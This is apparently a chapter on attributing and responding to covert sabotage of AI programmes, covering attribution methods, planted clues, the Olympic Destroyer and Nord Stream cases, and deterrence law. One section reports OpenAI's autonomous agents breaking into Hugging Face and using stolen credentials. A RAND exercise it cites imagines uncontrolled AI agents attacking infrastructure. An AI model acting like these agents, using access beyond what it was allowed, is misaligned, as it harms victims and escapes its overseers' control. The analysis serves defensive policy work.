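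Mandatory rules have a different drawback because they burden small firms more than large ones. A compliance bill of 50 million dollars is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 50 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns 500 million. Established firms may welcome expensive rules for this reason, and the electricity standards show how far an industry can shape its own regulation. If the rules drove out smaller laboratories, a saboteur would have fewer independent projects to stop, which could make the programme more fragile.

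Regulators can reduce this effect by applying the strictest duties only to sites or training runs above a certain size, and by opening publicly funded secure sites to smaller firms at cost. The threshold has to be low enough to include a small laboratory with an important method or model, since a rival will not choose its target by revenue. The case for subsidising such a laboratory is much stronger than the case for subsidising Meta, because the country may lose just as much and the laboratory has far less money to prevent the loss.

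## Finding out who carried out a covert attack and acting on it

Some attacks will succeed however well a government funds its defences. Engineers can repair a site without knowing who attacked it, but a government must identify the attacker to retaliate or to stop the same attacker returning. Attribution starts once investigators have ruled out ordinary faults and concluded that the damage was deliberate. Attribution is difficult but often possible. Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that governments have become better at it, and that much of the significant hostile activity in cyberspace has been attributed.

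### From the machines to the culprit

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as reducing uncertainty at three levels, and they reject the idea that investigators either solve a case or don't.

At the technical level, investigators ask how the attackers got in and what they did. They look for internet addresses, programs and habits that match earlier operations, because attackers reuse servers and code to save effort. A match is weak evidence unless the tool is rare. Researchers linked the Duqu spyware to the makers of Stuxnet because the two programs shared code that few people could have had. The attackers' working hours can also help identify them. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, they showed that activity on the group's servers dropped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.

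At the operational level, analysts combine these traces with other information, develop competing explanations and ask what the attack required. If it relied on unpublished details of a laboratory's training system, the attackers probably had an insider or had spied on the laboratory for a long time. At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts then ask who did it and why. Part of their job is to challenge the answer they are given, and if the stakes are high they can have a separate team repeat the whole analysis.

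Certainty usually falls from one level to the next. A log file may show which account changed a dataset, but it rarely shows who gave the order. The type of damage can suggest a motive, although attackers don't always cause the damage they intended. Rid and Buchanan point out that a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident during spying. Under MAIM, states are expected to signal their alarm through limited sabotage, so the victim would have to tell these possibilities apart. Motive is also weak evidence in an AI race, because several rivals would gain from the same delay.

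Evidence from outside the victim's network often settles who carried out an attack. In 1998 American investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies. Forensic data alone did not identify the attacker, so a military intelligence team added intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The combined evidence allowed investigators to trace the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. States with strong intelligence services therefore have an advantage over even the best private investigators.

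Identifying one person can also link an attack to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's online name to a man and found his photo albums. The researcher used details in the pictures to identify a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese army. Other security companies are more sceptical of this kind of research.

Rid and Buchanan warn that investigators tend to find the culprit they expect, and that how hard they investigate often depends on how much damage is visible. Both problems are serious for an AI programme, because American investigators may assume that China is responsible, and a training run with disappointing results may not be investigated at all. A laboratory could correct for the second problem by basing the effort on the value of what the intruder could have changed.

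### Preserving the evidence

Fast recovery can destroy evidence. When engineers restart a machine, they erase its working memory, and when they restore a clean checkpoint, they may overwrite the damaged one. Before repairs begin, someone should copy the memory, the suspect checkpoint, the code and the logs, then sign and store the copies and record everyone who handles them. Engineers can also set aside some of the affected machines so that investigators have original hardware to examine. Withdrawing 20 servers out of 1,000 reduces capacity by 2 per cent.

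A programme has to keep its logs for longer than an attack is likely to stay hidden. The CISA red team went unnoticed in a federal agency for about five months, by which time logs kept for only 90 days would no longer have shown how it got in. Much of the evidence may also belong to cloud providers and suppliers, so their contracts should set how long they keep it and how quickly they must hand it over. After a physical attack, police will want fragments and chemical residues from the same rooms that engineers want to clear. A company can settle who goes in first when it makes plans with the emergency services.

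### A clue that somebody could have planted

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine what they believed before finding a clue with how likely each suspect was to leave it. Suppose there are three suspects in an invented case. Before the clue, investigators give State A a 50 per cent chance of being responsible, State B 30 per cent and a criminal group, C, 20 per cent. They then find a piece of code previously seen only in B's operations. If B is guilty, there is a 60 per cent chance of finding it, since B sometimes uses new tools. If either of the others is guilty, the chance is 2 per cent. Then

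chance that B did it = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.93

This assumes that nobody would try to frame B. Suppose instead that A, if guilty, would plant B's code 30 per cent of the time, and that C would do so 5 per cent of the time. The chance of finding the code if A is guilty rises from 0.02 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.314. For C it becomes 0.069, and

chance that B did it = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.314 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.069) ≈ 0.51

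| Suspect | Before the clue | If nobody plants clues | If A plants it 30% of the time | If A plants it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50% | 5% | 45% | 57% |
| State B | 30% | 93% | 51% | 40% |
| Criminal group C | 20% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

In the last column, A is still the main suspect after a clue that seems to incriminate B. The clue even makes A slightly more likely to be responsible, because it nearly rules out C.

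More clues that are easy to fake add little. Suppose investigators also find that the attackers' computers used B's language, but that anyone who planted the code would have faked this too, and the fake would look the same as a trace B left by accident. The chance that B is guilty then rises only from 51 to 53 per cent. An intercepted message is harder to fake. Suppose investigators had a 40 per cent chance of obtaining a message that implicates B if B is guilty, and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. Finding one would raise the chance that B is guilty from 51 to about 95 per cent.

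American intelligence agencies use fixed terms for such probabilities. "Very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55. They state their confidence separately, based on the quality of their sources. An honest report based on the code alone might therefore give a roughly even chance that B is guilty, with low confidence.

The chance that a clue was planted is the hardest number to estimate. Edwards (2017) notes that people can copy, alter, create or delete digital records, and can disguise an attack as an accident or incompetence. Rid and Buchanan distrust mathematical models of cyber conflict because a formula can hide a lack of insight. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on.

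### Forged clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Researchers soon found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers. In the most striking match, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

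Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky then noticed that the record did not fit the rest of the program, which showed signs of newer tools. Somebody had copied the record from the North Korean malware. A forgery like this is itself evidence about who carried out the attack. In the invented case, suppose B would forge a clue against itself only 1 per cent of the time. If investigators can prove that B's code was planted, the chance that B is guilty falls to about 2 per cent and the chance that A is guilty rises to 92 per cent.

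Exposing the forgery did not identify the forger. Later that month the Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. A researcher at the security company FireEye also found links between the attackers' servers and earlier intrusions into American election systems. Russia had a motive, because the organisers had banned its national team over doping. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers. Russia denied involvement. American officials had reached their conclusion within weeks, but took 32 months to make a detailed public case.

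### Nord Stream and the changing list of suspects

The explosions that wrecked three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea on 26 September 2022 were clearly sabotage. Many Western commentators and some officials first suspected Russia, while Russia blamed Britain and the United States. In February 2023 the American journalist Seymour Hersh accused the US Navy, relying on one anonymous source. A month later American and German media reported that investigators were looking at a pro-Ukrainian group.

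German investigators followed ordinary police evidence. They identified a yacht rented with forged papers and found traces of explosives on board. German media reported that a speed-camera photograph helped identify one of the suspects. Sweden and Denmark closed their own inquiries in February 2024 without charging anyone, but Germany obtained an arrest warrant for a Ukrainian diver that June. Poland refused to extradite the diver in October 2025, and Italy handed over another Ukrainian suspect the following month.

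Ukraine's government denied involvement. Even if a court convicts the crew, prosecutors would need further evidence to show who gave the orders. Anyone who punished Russia in the first week because it seemed the obvious suspect would have acted on a theory that the German investigation later contradicted. The case also shows that naming an ally or partner as the culprit can be more awkward than naming an enemy. An American laboratory's attacker might be a friendly country that feared being left behind.

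### How OpenAI identified its own agents

Hugging Face knew when it disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had been inside its systems, but it did not know which model was driving the agent or who was operating it, according to the software company ElcomSoft. Both answers later came from the culprit's own records.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an internal monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began to investigate. On 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised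 that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility the next day.

It was clear after four days who owned the agents, but not how many there were. Until METR's review in August, people thought only one or two agents were involved, not about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI admitted it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent seemed to be exploring what it could do and wasn't trying to break things.

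Attribution was fast because the responsible company had good records, compared them with the victim's and told the truth. A hostile intelligence service would do none of this. But the case points to a suspect that investigators might overlook: another laboratory that doesn't know what its own systems have done. Before a government accuses a rival state, it can ask AI companies and cloud providers to search their logs for the stolen credentials. This search takes days and could prevent a serious mistake, especially if the victim is Chinese and the agents are American, or the reverse.

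### Choosing a response before the culprit is known

A RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency tested what officials might do in the meantime. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs with a total of 50 participants, including 17 current or former US government officials and staff. The participants played members of the National Security Council. They learned that a huge cyberattack from an unknown source had hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the next turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread around the world.

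In the first turn, participants wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the government would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate with it at the same time, so participants in every run wanted a way to attribute AI attacks quickly.

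They also looked for measures that would be right whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. For an AI programme, the equivalents would be preserving the evidence, restoring clean copies and warning other laboratories. If the programme recovers quickly, its government has more time to investigate before it has to decide how to respond.

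The exercise made the players' task easier by giving them a definite answer about who was responsible after one week, in the second turn. The Olympic and Nord Stream investigations took far longer. Like Two Moonshots, the exercise also left out the Chinese side.

### What a government knows and what it can prove

The US government usually succeeds in attributing major cyber operations, according to Gekker and colleagues, but finds it harder to offer proof that the public will believe. The accused state can then deny everything. Much of the best evidence comes from intercepted messages or human sources. If the government publishes it, the other side may change its codes or arrest an informant, removing the source that would have warned of the next attack. Collecting more evidence can also cause alarm. Banks (2019), in *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, notes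 that a state acting to protect itself in cyberspace can appear to others to be on the offensive.

The earlier attacker's calculation shows what publication might be worth. Suppose the victim's government can privately identify the attacker 80 per cent of the time. Acting alone, it can impose a loss of 4. If it can convince its allies, they join in and the loss is 10. If it can publish convincing proof in half of the cases it solves, then

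expected cost to the attacker = 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.6

In the original example, an attack that caused an eight-month delay was worth 4.8 to the attacker. If the government never publishes its evidence, the attacker loses only 3.2, so the attack is still worthwhile. A government that can sometimes publish proof would deter it.

Rid and Buchanan believe that officials are often too secretive. Publishing details, they argue, makes an accusation more credible, lets outsiders improve the analysis and helps other defenders. They contrast a 2012 speech by the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, who said that the United States could locate its attackers, with more detailed disclosures. The 2014 indictment included working hours and server names that outsiders could check. ORF America, a think tank, also wants governments to give clear evidence for their accusations.

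A government can sometimes avoid exposing a source by finding other evidence of the same fact. Once a spy has named the group responsible, investigators know where to search for a server record or a payment that they can publish. The government can also show the secret evidence to a few allies, which may be enough for joint sanctions but will not convince neutral countries or the accused state's own public.

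### Proposals for an independent attribution body

If people distrust governments' accusations, they might trust an independent organisation's more. In 2016 Microsoft proposed an intergovernmental body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It then paid for a RAND study of the idea, *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed well-known attacks and found no standard method for weighing evidence and no common scale of confidence. Some investigators never published a conclusion. The US government, for instance, did not publicly accuse China of stealing millions of personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, although many people believed China had done it.

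Davis and colleagues recommended a standing consortium of companies, researchers and other non-state members. It would investigate only major attacks, publish its evidence and conclusions, and leave punishment to others. Governments would have no seats because, Davis told CyberScoop, including them would make the politics too difficult (*International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*). The Internet Governance Project (2017) saw the same reasoning behind efforts to keep states from controlling the internet's technical management. It also noted that Davis and colleagues insisted on including members from rival countries.

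The proposal has a serious weakness for covert sabotage because the consortium would lack secret intelligence. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail to solve some cases, and these would probably include the attacks that states hide most carefully. An AI laboratory might also refuse to show its training code to a body whose members included foreign competitors. Microsoft's sponsorship is another reason for caution, since a large technology company would gain influence over accusations that are now made mainly by governments.

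No one has set up the consortium in the form RAND proposed. The CyberPeace Institute, founded in Geneva in 2019 with Microsoft's support, does part of the consortium's intended work by documenting attacks and the harm they cause. The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller explains why a full attribution body needs more than technical skill. After investigators link several intrusions to one group of hackers, they still have to link that group to a state, and that step often relies on limited evidence and the accuser's reputation. Kaspersky argues on its site Securelist for making the technical part of attribution more open. Its work on Olympic Destroyer supports the argument, because anyone with a copy of the malware could check the company's findings.

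States can also create such a body themselves. In 2018 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave it the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Two years later its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three of them. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, but many other governments accepted it. The organisation already had a treaty, inspectors and laboratories, none of which exists for attacks on AI. A more modest start would be a list of outside experts whom AI laboratories in several countries agree in advance to admit after an incident.

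### When a state is legally responsible

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its organs do, including its army and intelligence services. It is responsible for what private people do only in limited cases, mainly if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operations, so paying, training and equipping the rebels was not enough to make the United States responsible for what they did.

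A rival state could avoid legal responsibility by supporting a criminal group and letting it choose its own targets. Investigators might prove beyond doubt that the group had damaged a data centre and still have no legal case against the rival state. *Honing Cyber Attribution* suggests estimating how likely a particular state is to delegate attacks, to correct technical findings that identify the wrong party. This might improve an intelligence assessment, but a state's habit of using criminals doesn't prove that it ordered a particular attack.

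The same test limits a state's responsibility for runaway AI agents. If agents like those at OpenAI broke into a Chinese laboratory, the break-in would not be an act of the American state just because the company is American. China would have to show that American officials had directed the agents, or argue that the United States had breached a duty to stop harm it knew about. How far that duty extends in cyberspace is disputed.

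If a state is responsible for the sabotage, the victim state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise break its obligations to that state. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other side stop or repair the damage. Force is lawful only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the UN Security Council's approval, and sabotaging a training run would probably not count as an armed attack. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law itself, even if it made an honest mistake.

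CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* explains that all UN members agreed to a set of norms for cyberspace in 2021, but argues that agreement alone is not enough. One norm rules out damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. A government can strengthen its case that this norm covers its AI sites by designating them as critical infrastructure, as Britain did for data centres.

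### Declaring a response in advance

Gekker and colleagues propose a national AI deterrence strategy with a detailed, mostly secret policy to guide officials and a short public statement to warn rivals that attacks have consequences, without specifying them. The secret policy would match kinds of hostile act, such as theft of model weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on suppliers and coercion of staff, to levels of response, including sanctions and diplomatic measures. It would also have to set out how the government acts when the accused state disputes the evidence. No American office is currently in charge of this work.

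If a public warning names certain sites as vital, a rival learns which ones to attack. Gekker and colleagues therefore want a statement that shows resolve without describing weaknesses.

The paper's section on deterrence ranks it tenth in importance, but this seems to be an error. The scores in the appendix put it first, at 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence with laboratories at 46.75. This lead means very little, because an expert's top mark counts as 100 and the next as 10. With at most 14 people voting, one expert switching between those two marks would move the average by more than six points. The experts also disagreed about deterrence more than about any other item in the top ten.

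### The risk of punishing the wrong party

How sure a government must be depends on what it plans to do. Let *G* be the benefit of a response against the real culprit and *H* the harm if the target is innocent. The response is better than doing nothing if the chance of guilt, *p*, satisfies

p > H / (G + H)

The figures below are invented.

| Response | Benefit if right (*G*) | Harm if wrong (*H*) | Chance of guilt needed |
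|---|---|---|---|
| Asking privately for an explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Sanctions on named officials | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Broad economic sanctions | 6 | 9 | 60% |
| Military strike | 10 | 190 | 95% |

In the case with three suspects, the planted-code problem left the probability that State B was responsible at 51 per cent. That would justify a private approach or limited sanctions, but not broad ones. The intercepted message raised the probability to just over 95 per cent, enough for even a strike to pass the test. But a strike would then gain only about 1 on average, while broad sanctions would gain more than 5. A government therefore has to compare a response with milder ones as well as with doing nothing.

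Staying silent in public can also be sensible. In Edwards's model, a victim is sometimes better off tolerating an attack than assigning blame. A government might say nothing because its evidence is weak, it needs to protect a source, or an accusation would oblige it to retaliate when it would prefer not to. But other rivals may notice and expect their own attacks to be tolerated.

Automatic punishment is especially risky because it gives outsiders a reason to forge evidence. If the United States had promised to strike back at China within days of any sabotage, a third country that wanted the two to fight would need only one convincing forgery. That country would gain less from forgery if the response were slower and the range of possible targets wider.

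An innocent state accused of covert sabotage also struggles to clear its name because it can't prove that it did nothing. American and Chinese researchers working with the Carnegie Endowment found that their countries already disagree about public attribution in ways that damage relations. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted a private channel to Beijing for an incident involving a rogue AI. The same channel could let an accused government answer the evidence, or report that it had found the culprit in one of its own laboratories, before the victim announced a punishment that would be hard to withdraw.
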